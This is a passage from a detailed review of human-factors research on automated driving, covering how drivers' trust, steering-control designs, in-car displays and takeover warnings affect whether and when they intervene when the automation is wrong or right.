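Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain continually predicts what the senses will deliver and responds to errors in those predictions. A manual driver approaching a stopped vehicle expects its image to grow at a modest rate. If it grows faster, the driver brakes or steers to bring the view back in line with the prediction. A driver who believes that the car will brake expects the image to grow quickly for a moment and then stop growing, and so tolerates faster growth before concluding that something is wrong.

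At constant speed, looming (the closing speed divided by the gap) equals one divided by the time left before impact. The steering times therefore suggest that the median low-trust driver began steering at a looming of roughly 0.52 per second, and the median high-trust driver at roughly 0.91 per second.

This explanation draws on an earlier simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), which found a similar pattern with simpler automation. Some drivers had adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the vehicle ahead, and others had ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed. When the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than the users of ordinary cruise control.

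The theory explains less well why drivers who reported the same trust behaved so differently. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the high-trust drivers who crashed had stopped predicting the motion of the car ahead and were following events only in general terms. Such a driver would need to resume detailed predictions before noticing that one had failed. They also consider that these drivers may have accumulated visual evidence more slowly, or that the trust ratings were too crude to separate people with different beliefs. The track experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because the researchers did not vary the drivers' beliefs.

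If some drivers had disengaged during the half-hour before the obstacle, their earlier behaviour might reveal it. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the complete drives of 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing:

- looking at the road ahead relatively little
- keeping the gaze concentrated on the centre of the road
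- responding slowly to reminders to look ahead

A driver can fail to supervise by looking away or by staring ahead without taking much in, so the first and second patterns are compatible even though they seem opposite. Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern, found in about 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm that combined measures of all three patterns classified these drivers very accurately. It was developed with data from only 54 people and may partly have fitted the peculiarities of this group, so it needs testing on drivers whose data were not used to develop it.

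### What the reminders changed

In the Volvo experiments, Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. A member of the research team watched each driver on video and triggered a message, such as "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road", after long or repeated glances away. If the driver ignored it, more insistent reminders followed, with added signals such as a sound.

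Drivers who were required to hold the wheel also received a message after five seconds without contact, and a message with a sound after ten. This was stricter than the European rule at the time, which required a visual warning after 15 seconds and a sound after 30. As the obstacle approached, 28 of the 30 drivers in this group had at least one hand on the wheel.

None of this made drivers steer sooner. In the third experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers who could take their hands off. The difference was not statistically significant.

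Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that drivers' response does not depend on a hands-on-wheel rule, but their groups were too small to exclude a sizeable effect on crashes. Thirty per cent of drivers with the rule crashed, compared with 26 per cent of those without it. The rule could have lowered the crash rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. The safer conclusion is that keeping hands on the wheel does not always prevent these crashes, since nine drivers crashed under the rule.

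The effect of reminders to look at the road is even less certain, because every driver received them when they looked away. Without a group that never received reminders, we can't tell whether they reduced the crash rate, which was 28 per cent. The result does show that a monitoring system can keep drivers looking at the road while more than a quarter of them still hit something in front of them.

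A hands-on-wheel rule may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to notice an obstacle. A driver holding the wheel feels an unexpected turn and may resist it before thinking about it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers who ignored reminders to look ahead had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them then intervened successfully.

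### When the car steers towards a motorcyclist

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged a steering error of this kind at Delft University of Technology in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 used a fixed-base simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push against their hands. They drove on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly crossed into the opposite lane to overtake traffic moving at 40 km/h. They could steer but had no control over the pedals.

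In each automated drive, the car behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist. Its planned path crossed the motorcyclist's and would lead to a side collision unless the driver steered away. George and colleagues designed the failure to imitate a perception error in a Level 2 car, although the driver of a real Level 2 car could also have braked.

They compared two ways of dividing control:

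- In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at all times, and the car follows the combined result.
- In **traded control**, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel with a torque above 0.2 newton metres, which is a light touch. The driver then has full control. When the driver has relaxed their grip for more than a second, the automation gradually takes over again.

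Each participant drove once manually and then completed eight automated drives, four with each method, in random order. The motorcyclist's position varied between drives.

| | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Smallest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Greatest force used by the driver | Lower | 0.57 |
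| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and all except the higher number of takeovers clearly favour shared control. However, two of the comparisons may overstate the benefit. Under traded control, a reaction began when the driver applied enough torque to disengage the automation, whereas under shared control it began when the driver and the automation were pushing against each other. A driver who was just holding the wheel could therefore be recorded as reacting under shared control as soon as the automation began to turn the wheel, without having noticed the motorcyclist. George and colleagues' rules for counting takeovers differed between the two conditions in a similar way.

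Time to collision is a better basis for comparison because it depends on where the vehicles were, regardless of who or what was turning the wheel. The difference between the two methods was much smaller on this measure, and its p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for the eight comparisons that George and colleagues made between them. Their behavioural measures did not include a count of collisions, so the experiment gives some evidence that shared control keeps drivers further from danger but does not show that it prevents crashes.

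The experiment is also a weak test of over-reliance in drivers who do not expect an error. George and colleagues had told participants that the system was still in development, might detect objects falsely and could cause a collision. The failure occurred in every automated drive. By the second or third, drivers knew that the car would steer towards somebody and only had to work out when, whereas the main difficulty on the Volvo track was realising that the car would fail at all.

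### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues were mainly interested in meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep some control over automated systems and responsibility for what those systems do. It requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and responsibility for that behaviour to be traceable to at least one person. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with statements about control, responsibility, safety, trust and how well they and the car had understood each other.

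With shared control, participants felt safer and more in control, trusted the car more, understood it better and felt more strongly that they were working with it. George and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high with both methods and did not differ significantly.

Drivers who felt responsible for supervising the car could still have an interface that made supervision difficult. Some said this feeling weakened when traded control left them with nothing to do, and one participant felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a manoeuvre.

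The clearest reason not to use such ratings as a measure of safety is that drivers reported more control after slower reactions. George and colleagues had expected the opposite. Shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control, which counts against complacency as an explanation. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger movement of the wheel, which might feel more like being in control than a small early correction. A manufacturer that chose the interface with the highest ratings could end up with one that encourages late intervention.

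Drivers also felt that the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed against each other more, although the car was following a recorded path and did not adapt to them. Gentle steering forces were apparently enough to create an impression of mutual understanding, and a driver with that impression may expect the car to detect what they see.

The force on the wheel also signals what the car is about to do, and several participants said that subtle forces helped them understand this. In the motorcyclist event, the same force pushed the wheel towards a collision. The force is useful only if the driver checks the car's plan against the road. A driver who does so can detect the error early, perhaps before the car has moved sideways, but one who takes the force as advice may think the way is clear.

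### Correct warnings, silence and false reassurance

A correct warning could remove the conflict by telling the driver that the car will not handle the situation. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a prompt before the lead car moved aside would make drivers start predicting the motion ahead sooner, and so respond sooner. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same event.

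This result came from a car that imitated Level 3, so the warning was not the only difference between the tests. The request came early enough that the driver was already steering manually when the obstacle appeared. A Level 2 driver warned halfway through the event would have less time and might still expect the car to help. The experiments suggest that people handle this obstacle well when they know they must do all the driving. They do not establish that adding a warning to the Level 2 car would have prevented all 21 crashes.

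After takeover requests, drivers in Pipkorn's experiments looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds, partly because they glanced at the instrument cluster and other places inside the car. Even a correct request can therefore take some of a driver's attention off the road just as a hazard arrives.

Messages can also be wrong, and the driver's correct response then depends on what the car is doing. The table applies to a Level 2 driver who can see the road clearly.

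| Message | Car is about to hit something | Car is driving safely |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Intervene | Keep watching |
| **Request to take over** | Intervene | Check the road; taking over is needless but understandable |
| **"Road clear"** | Intervene | Keep watching |
| **Wrong reason for braking** | Intervene if the braking is too weak | Let the car brake and watch it more closely |

The Volvo track experiments tested drivers who received no message when the car was about to hit something. To measure the harm of false reassurance, a researcher would stage the same obstacle and show "road clear" to a randomly chosen half of the drivers. Comparing a misleading message in one situation with no message in another would mix the effect of the message with the difficulty of the situation.

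Such an experiment would need many drivers. Suppose 28 per cent crash when the car is silent and 40 per cent crash when it displays false reassurance. If each driver is surprised only once, the researcher would need about 240 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The two groups together would be more than six times the number of drivers who had to intervene on the Volvo track. An experiment on mistimed warnings would need a similarly large group for each timing the researcher wants to compare.

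It is much cheaper to show people a video or let them ride as passengers, then ask how safe they felt and whether they would have taken over. But their answers are a poor substitute for watching drivers intervene. In the Delft simulator, the drivers who felt most in control tended to have reacted more slowly.

A fall in trust after a faulty explanation may also be reasonable rather than a sign of under-reliance. Suppose the car brakes correctly for a pedestrian, but the display says it is braking for a cyclist. The driver should let the car brake, but the mistake may mean that the car has misidentified what is ahead, which could matter in the next few seconds. To use invented figures, suppose the odds of a failure are normally 1 to 1,000, and such a mistake is 20 times as likely when a failure is coming. After the mistake, the odds are 1 to 50. If the driver considers a missed takeover 50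 times as bad as a needless one, intervening is then a borderline choice. A researcher who scored every loss of trust as an error would penalise drivers for drawing a reasonable conclusion.

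## Testing drivers who doubt a correct car or face two systems that disagree

The drivers who hit the stationary car on the Volvo track left the automation in control for too long, but other drivers switch it off when it is working properly. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey of people who use these systems. In it, 76 per cent said they disengage the system when they don't trust it, 68 per cent when driving is fun, and only 22 per cent when they notice they are getting sleepy.

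Some drivers also switch the system off because they are embarrassed by how the car's behaviour affects other people on the road. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports this from interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Other users disengaged the system because it did something dangerous, such as steering into oncoming traffic. A count of disengagements on public roads mixes all these cases, so researchers study needless takeovers by staging situations in which they know the car is right.

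### Overtaking in fog

Fog is a convenient way to test drivers who doubt a correct car, because radar can detect vehicles that the driver can't see. In a 2019 experiment with a simulated Level 4 car, Woide and colleagues found that drivers cancelled 83 per cent of the car's overtaking manoeuvres when they could see only 50 metres ahead, compared with 2 per cent in clear conditions. When the car stayed behind a slow vehicle in clear conditions, drivers cancelled that decision 95 per cent of the time.

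The 83 per cent figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Drivers had been told to question the car's decisions, and the practice drive gave them another reason to doubt it: a shortcoming in its radar had made it brake harshly and abandon an overtaking manoeuvre.

In 2022, Woide and colleagues tested whether a display could reduce these interventions. Twenty-eight people rode in a similar Level 4 simulator while the car overtook a slower vehicle four times, always with 50 metres of visibility. The researchers told participants that the radar worked in any visibility and asked them to intervene whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. To reject a manoeuvre, participants held the brake until they heard a tone. The car then pulled in behind the slower vehicle and kept driving itself, so they did not have to take over the steering.

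Half the participants had a screen in the centre console showing a bird's-eye view of the course of the road and the surrounding traffic, including vehicles hidden by the fog. Half of those with this view and half of those without it encountered oncoming traffic. Drivers who had both the view and oncoming traffic could watch a vehicle approach on the screen and check that it emerged from the fog when expected.

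Those drivers rejected 18 per cent of the manoeuvres. The other three groups rejected 68 per cent on average, with no significant differences between them. The bird's-eye view therefore helped only when drivers could verify it. When there was no oncoming traffic, drivers with the view trusted the car less and felt more conflict with it than drivers without the bird's-eye view. An empty road on the screen could mean that the road was clear or that the radar had missed something, and these drivers could not tell which.

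Drivers seem to have generalised little from what they verified. Everyone with the bird's-eye view could confirm that it drew the vehicle in front correctly, but this did not convince them that it would also show oncoming vehicles. Woide and colleagues recommend leaving such a display on all the time, because a driver who first sees it during a risky manoeuvre has had no chance to check it.

The effect is less certain than the difference between 18 and 68 per cent suggests, because each group had only seven people. The published test of this difference seems to treat the 112 manoeuvres as if each involved a different person. Woide and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for repeated decisions by the same driver. In that model, the extra reduction in the odds of rejection from having both the view and the traffic was statistically significant (p = 0.040), but it could be anywhere from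 14 to more than 99 per cent.

Drivers may also have trusted the display on too little evidence. If a driver has seen it announce four oncoming vehicles and miss none, it could still be missing up to 53 per cent of them, by the same calculation used to find the highest miss rate consistent with a small study's results. After 20 correct announcements and no misses, the limit is 14 per cent. The driver cannot make up for a miss by watching the road, because two vehicles approaching each other, each travelling at 100 km/h, close a 50-metre gap in 0.9 seconds.

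### Whether reassurance suppresses needed takeovers

The car was always right in the fog experiment, so any display that persuaded drivers not to take over would have looked like an improvement. A picture of a clear road, unconnected to the radar, might have worked as well if drivers believed it. But a display that prevents needless takeovers may also stop drivers from taking over when they should.

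In *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of driving in complex urban environments, giving drivers the car's information about its surroundings reduced how often they chose to disengage the automation and did not slow their takeovers. This is evidence against the idea that such information makes drivers slow to respond, but average response times exclude drivers who never respond. Fewer disengagements are also an improvement only if the avoided ones were unnecessary.

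Whether a display that reduces interventions does more good than harm depends on how often the car fails. Suppose it cuts needless interventions from 68 to 18 per cent, as in the fog, but also cuts necessary ones from 90 to 60 per cent. If a missed intervention is 50 times as bad as a needless one, the display does more good than harm as long as the car is wrong in fewer than about 3 per cent of manoeuvres. For a head-on collision, a ratio of 1,000 might be more realistic, which would lower the limit to about 0.17 per cent, or one manoeuvre in 600.

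A display may avoid this drawback if drivers can check it when they have to decide. In the fog, drivers could check the display's record but not what it was showing about the road beyond 50 metres. On a clear road, a driver can compare the screen with the view ahead and may notice that a stopped vehicle is missing from the screen. The display could then reduce needless interventions and increase necessary ones, which would improve drivers' sensitivity rather than just change how readily they intervene.

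How easily drivers can make that comparison will depend on what the display shows. *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* proposes adding the car's planned path to the driver's view in a Level 3 car, along with transparent blue boxes around road users likely to contribute to a crash. If a stopped vehicle has no box, the car may have failed to detect it or may have classed it as harmless, and the driver can't tell which. A path drawn straight through the vehicle is more alarming, but the display might show the same path for a car that is going to brake in its lane. To reveal the error, the display would also have to show where the car plans to stop.

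Testing for suppressed takeovers requires events in which the car is wrong. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) staged such events in *From Awareness to Intent*, where 48 people drove a Level 2 simulator with augmented-reality displays on the windscreen. The automation failed silently because its internal model of the surroundings did not match reality. Researchers can use such failures to test whether a display helps drivers take over when they need to. To measure needless takeovers as well, they need matching events in which the car is right, like those that He, Kanaan and Donmez built into their Level 2 simulator.

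Such an experiment needs more people than the fog study had. About 32 drivers with the display and 32 without it, each facing one surprise failure, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 60 per cent in the share of drivers who intervene when they need to.

### Drivers who want the car to break a rule

Better information can settle a disagreement about whether the road is clear, but it helps less when the driver and the car agree about the facts and the driver wants to do something illegal. In *Law and order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) studied the second situation with an online survey and a virtual-reality experiment, both in Germany.

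In the survey, 49 people watched three short videos from inside an automated car that obeyed the law. In one, the car drove at the speed limit while other cars overtook it. In another, it drove past a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on. In the third, it stayed the required distance behind the vehicle ahead, and other drivers kept pulling into the gap.

| | Would do it themselves | Wanted the car to do it |
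|---|---|---|
| Stop in the no-stopping zone | 35 of 49 | 16 of 49 |
| Drive faster | 31 of 49 | 9 of 49 |
| Close the gap ahead | 29 of 49 | 9 of 49 |

Most people thus wanted the car to be more law-abiding than they were themselves. But at least half said they would take over in each situation, and about three-quarters said they would do so to pick up the friend. Stampf and colleagues suggest that people want to remain responsible for breaking the law.

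The experiment put 30 people aged 18 to 34 in a similar situation with a headset. Their task was to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. They could stop beside him, or drive on to a parking area and wait about a minute for him to walk there. In the automated drives, the steering wheel retracted and the pedals did nothing. Participants gave spoken commands, which an experimenter carried out from a keyboard. When someone asked the car to stop illegally, it responded in one of three ways:

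- **Shifting control and responsibility.** The car asked whether the driver wanted to take over. If so, the wheel extended and the driver stopped the car manually.
- **Shifting responsibility only.** The car asked whether it should stop there anyway, and did so if the driver confirmed.
- **Shifting neither.** The car refused and drove to the parking area.

For comparison, participants also drove manually, either without help or with a spoken warning if they slowed down to stop in the zone. Everyone drove under each of these conditions twice, once with other cars parked illegally nearby and once without. Participants rated their feelings of conflict and their trust on five-point scales, and the parked cars made no significant difference to either.

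| | Illegal stops in 60 drives | Changed their mind | Felt conflict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 52 | – | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Manual with warning | 47 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Control and responsibility shift | 41 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Responsibility shifts | 46 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Neither shifts | 0 | – | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Asking drivers to accept responsibility rarely changed their minds. In the drives where the car offered to hand over control or asked for confirmation, participants requested an illegal stop 93 times and gave up the idea only six times. Ignorance of the rule does not explain this, since 23 participants said they had known the man was in a no-stopping zone, and five said they realised it only when the car pointed it out.

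Drivers felt about as much conflict when the car only warned them during manual driving as when it refused to obey. Stampf and colleagues think drivers may take the warning as a judgement on their behaviour. Neither conflict nor trust differed significantly between the three automated responses, and a Bayesian analysis also favoured no difference. Stampf and colleagues suggest that cars should refuse illegal requests, because refusal prevented every violation and did not reduce trust in the car.

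That recommendation goes further than the experiment can support. Refusal delayed participants by about a minute, and they always picked up the man. Someone who needs to stop because a passenger is choking would have a much better reason to object, and the car may have no way to detect the emergency. Four participants said having a request questioned or rejected lowered their trust. Manual driving scored lower on trust partly because the questionnaire also covered whether the car drove well enough for the person to do something else, such as reading.

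A Level 2 driver is already responsible for driving and has working pedals, so the manual drive with a warning is the closest comparison. Drivers in this condition began to stop illegally 55 times and drove on after the warning eight times. Researchers should record interventions to make such stops separately from under-reliance, because a driver who overrides the car to stop for a friend has not misjudged what it can do, and more accurate trust would not change the decision.

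### When a roadside display and an in-car display disagree

Sometimes two systems give a driver conflicting advice, and the driver has no obvious reason to prefer either. Richard, Hoekstra-Atwood and colleagues (2017), in *Driver Responses to Incongruent V2V and V2I Safety Critical Information* (V2V is vehicle-to-vehicle communication and V2I is vehicle-to-infrastructure communication), created such conflicts at a junction with traffic lights. Participants wanted to turn left across oncoming traffic. A roadside display and an in-car display helped them judge whether the gap was large enough, but the two did not always change at the same moment.

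Two displays can disagree even when both have detected the same vehicle. Suppose the roadside display advises against turning when an oncoming vehicle is less than seven seconds away, while the in-car display does so only when it is less than five seconds away. When the vehicle is between five and seven seconds away, only the roadside display advises waiting. Neither display is faulty, because they apply different safety margins.

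In both experiments, participants used a simulator that reproduced only part of the driving task. They encountered the turn repeatedly and indicated whether they would go. Richard and colleagues varied the size of the gap, the type of display and whether participants could see the oncoming traffic, and they compared people of different ages.

Participants relied on the displays mainly when something blocked their view of oncoming traffic. They preferred the roadside display, but some relied on the in-car display when the roadside one was cautious. When the two conflicted, participants performed inconsistently.

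Switching away from a cautious display is worrying if drivers do it to go sooner. Suppose each display wrongly advises against 10 per cent of safe gaps and fails to warn about 2 per cent of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. How the driver combines the two displays' advice then matters a great deal.

| Driver's rule | Safe gaps refused | Unsafe gaps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one display | 10% | 2% |
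| Turn only if both allow it | 19% | 0.04% |
| Turn if either allows it | 1% | 4% |

A driver who always believes the more permissive display accepts twice as many unsafe gaps as a driver with a single display. A driver who waits for both displays to indicate a safe gap accepts far fewer unsafe gaps but sometimes waits unnecessarily. If both displays use the same roadside sensor, however, the share of unsafe gaps accepted could stay close to 2 per cent.

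Waiting is therefore usually the sensible response to a disagreement when the driver's view is blocked. A driver with a clear view can check the gap directly, and most participants seem to have done so.

Participants judged gaps and did not supervise an automated car, so we cannot infer from the experiments what a Level 2 driver would do. That driver would also have to interpret the car's behaviour. If the car keeps its speed while a roadside sign warns of a queue, the driver may take the steady speed as a sign that it is safe to continue, although the car may have no access to the sign's information. An experiment on this conflict would have to vary the car's behaviour as well as the two messages, and include cases in which each source is the correct one.

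### When the driver and the car turn the wheel in different directions

Drivers can also physically resist the car's steering. If the car steers to avoid a pedestrian and the startled driver grips the wheel to hold it straight, the driver may block a correct manoeuvre before deciding whether to trust it. But if the car is steering the wrong way, resisting it may prevent a crash.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, measured both possibilities with 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a fixed-base simulator. Participants steered manually at a constant 60 km/h, so this was not Level 2 driving. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead. A car braking at 6 m/s² would need 23 metres to stop, and only 17 were available. The automation therefore steered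 left around the obstacle and returned to the lane.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 16. In the decoupled group, the steering wheel no longer controlled the car while the automation was avoiding an obstacle, although the driver could still feel it turn. In the other two groups the wheel stayed coupled to the car, and the automation resisted the driver either strongly or weakly. The resistance, which engineers call impedance, was proportional to the difference between the wheel's actual angle and the angle set by the automation:

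torque = k × difference in angle

Here k was 18.46 newton metres per radian for the strong version and 5.96 for the weak one. A driver holding the wheel 30 degrees (0.52 radians) from the automation's angle would have to overcome about 9.7 newton metres with the strong version and 3.1 with the weak one.

The experimenters told everyone that the automation would always help with obstacles, and advised them to keep their hands on the wheel. The automation worked correctly for eight obstacles over nine drives. In the tenth drive, it ignored an obstacle for half of each group, and steered the other half into oncoming traffic although there was no obstacle to avoid.

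| Collisions | Decoupled | Strong resistance | Weak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation ignored an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation steered into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, giving drivers more influence over the steering caused more collisions. With weak resistance, drivers hit 23 per cent of the obstacles that the automation would otherwise have avoided. When the automation steered into traffic, five of the eight drivers with weak resistance prevented a collision. Drivers facing strong resistance reported that they recognised the automation's error but found it hard to overpower it in time. These differences were statistically significant, but those when the automation ignored an obstacle were not. Some drivers in the decoupled group nevertheless said they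 had relied on the automation in that situation and had reacted late or not at all.

The safer design depends on how often the automation steers when it shouldn't. Strong resistance prevented 23 more collisions than weak resistance in 128 correct manoeuvres (18 per cent), but allowed four more in eight false ones (50 per cent). If these rates are accurate and all collisions are equally serious, strong resistance is safer when there are fewer than about 36 false manoeuvres for every 100 correct ones. If a collision caused by the automation counts as five times as bad as one it fails to prevent, the limit falls to about seven.

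These limits are very rough because each failure condition had only eight drivers. They also leave out the failures in which the automation did not respond to an obstacle, where the weak version may again have been better. Still, if the experiment had ended after the ninth drive, decoupling the wheel would have looked like the best design, with no collisions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the resistance so that the automation resists strongly when its confidence is high and gives way easily when its confidence is low. This would help when the system is wrong and has low confidence, but it would make matters worse when the system is wrong and has high confidence, because the driver would then have to override it against the strongest resistance.

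Drivers may also differ in how they respond to a wheel that pushes back. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested 32 drivers in a simulator where they shared control with the automation during takeovers. Safety improved overall, but in urgent takeovers, after another vehicle braked suddenly, shared control increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. The design could therefore make an emergency harder for some drivers even if it improves safety on average. Zhou and colleagues propose training drivers to use it.

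Some Level 2 cars already have cooperative steering, which keeps lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane. Ford and Nissan systems used it at the time of a survey of 1,260 vehicle owners, according to InCabin USA's *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2026), the description of a conference session about the survey. A driver who dislikes passing close to a lorry can move over slightly without switching the system off. This removes one reason for needless disengagement, but a researcher who counts only disengagements will miss many of the moments when the driver disagrees with the car's steering. Recording the force that the driver applies to the wheel would capture those moments.

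## Timing, staging and wording the warnings

Warnings are for drivers who have not noticed a danger, or who have seen it and expect the car to deal with it, rather than for those already pushing against the steering wheel, who know that something is wrong. The designer has to choose how early to warn, in how many stages, through which senses and with how much explanation. Warning earlier gives the driver more time, but the car has less information about what lies ahead, so more of its warnings will be unnecessary.

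### How early to warn

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on Level 3 automation to find out how large a time budget drivers need. They contrast an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured mostly in simulators, with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The drivers of those cars were probably testing them and already watching the road, so their times may be closer to those of attentive Level 2 drivers.

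The time budget has to be longer than the takeover time, because the driver still has to avoid the hazard after resuming control. Liang and colleagues therefore define it as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 240 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds.

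The 6-second buffer has less support than it appears to. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one. Testing only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, cannot show whether 10 would be better or 6 would be enough. One experiment in the review tested the buffer itself, at 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit.

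Converting seconds into road distance makes the choice easier to judge. At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres per second, so five seconds is about 139 metres. If the time budget is T and the driver starts braking after t seconds, the distance left is v(T − t), where v is the speed. To stop within that distance, the driver has to brake at

a = v / [2(T − t)]

The table shows the braking that a driver travelling at 100 km/h would need, in metres per second squared.

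| Time budget | Distance | Driver who takes 2.7 s | Driver who takes 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 139 m | 6.0 | Cannot stop |
| 7 s | 194 m | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 s | 278 m | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 12 s | 333 m | 1.5 | 1.9 |

With five seconds' warning, an average driver has to brake hard, and one who is slow to react hits the obstacle unless there is room to steer round it. With seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, the average driver can brake comfortably, but the slow one still has to brake hard. The same warning time allows gentler braking at lower speeds, because the braking required is proportional to speed. One study in the review found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

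Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They do not estimate where the decline begins, and the studies they cite differ on this. One identified 10 seconds as safe and efficient, while in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

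These budgets apply to Level 3 drivers, who may look away from the road. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports track tests of both levels for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At Level 2, drivers took hold of the wheel 1.3 seconds after a visual message with a seat vibration. In a car that imitated Level 3, they took over 2.3 seconds after an urgent message with automatic braking. The cars and alerts differed, so the one-second gap does not measure the difference between the levels. The Level 2 drivers were also doing email and web tasks at the experimenters' request, which a Level 2 driver should not do.

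A Level 2 warning can help even if it comes no earlier than the error. In another of these experiments, a Level 2 car began to drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a tablet. When drivers received a visual message and a seat vibration as the drift began, only one of 54 needed the experimenter to tell them to take control. Without an alert, 23 of 49 did. The other 26 took control after 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers who received the alert.

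### One stage or two

A staged warning can be a two-step takeover request or a monitoring request. In a two-step request, the first signal means that the driver will soon have to take over, and the second means that the driver must do so now. A monitoring request is a signal only to watch the road, and often no takeover follows.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2023) compared a two-step request with a single one. Fifty-four people aged 18 to 40 drove a simulator built around a complete Ford Fusion. Each faced four situations that required them to take control, one at each automation level from 0 to 3. At Level 3, the experimenters asked them to watch a video on a tablet.

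Drivers with the staged design saw the text "Takeover control" at the bottom of the instrument cluster and heard a beep about five seconds later. The message was the same at every level. Drivers with the simultaneous design saw a red box with a pictogram and text, and heard a voice at the same moment. The text and voice told them what to do in that situation, such as pressing the brake to switch off the cruise control.

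Drivers with the simultaneous design responded slightly sooner at every level, but no difference was statistically significant. After the Level 1 takeover, the staged group's maximum braking and variation in speed increased more than the simultaneous group's. The simultaneous group glanced away from the road and at the instrument cluster less often at all levels, but the difference was significant only at Level 3. The designs did not differ in glance duration, the proportion of long glances, or ratings of trust and usability.

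The study found no significant differences in response time, but the designs may still have differed. If the two groups were the same size, a difference had to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Takeover times in similar experiments have a standard deviation of roughly one second, so the study could easily have missed a delay of half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. The few significant results are also weak evidence, because testing at least six measures at four levels would produce about one significant result by chance alone.

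Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of staging, because the designs also differed in wording, colour and type of sound. The simultaneous group may have driven more smoothly because a voice told them which control to use. Drivers watching the video could also have missed the silent text, and would then have received only one warning from the staged design, five seconds late. Separating the effects of staging and wording would require four groups, with each wording presented both in stages and all at once.

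*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) varied the gap between the two stages and kept the wording constant. Thirty-two people aged 19 to 26 played Tetris on a phone in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please" and then, seven seconds before an obstacle, "take over please". The obstacle left one lane free, and there was no other traffic.

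| Average | 3 s gap | 5 s gap | 7 s gap | 9 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled between warnings | 83 m | 139 m | 194 m | 250 m |
| Hand on wheel, after first warning | 3.30 s | 3.64 s | 4.37 s | 5.39 s |
| Takeover, after second warning | 1.52 s | 1.15 s | 1.25 s | 1.52 s |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 23.7 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues recommend a five-second gap between the first and second warnings. With a three-second gap, drivers' hands reached the wheel an average of about 0.3 seconds after the second warning, so many drivers were still getting ready when they should have been acting. This helps to explain why they took over more slowly than with a five-second gap. With a nine-second gap, drivers' hands were on the wheel more than three seconds before the second warning, yet takeover was again slower. Drivers may have lost concentration, as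 Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest, or felt no hurry.

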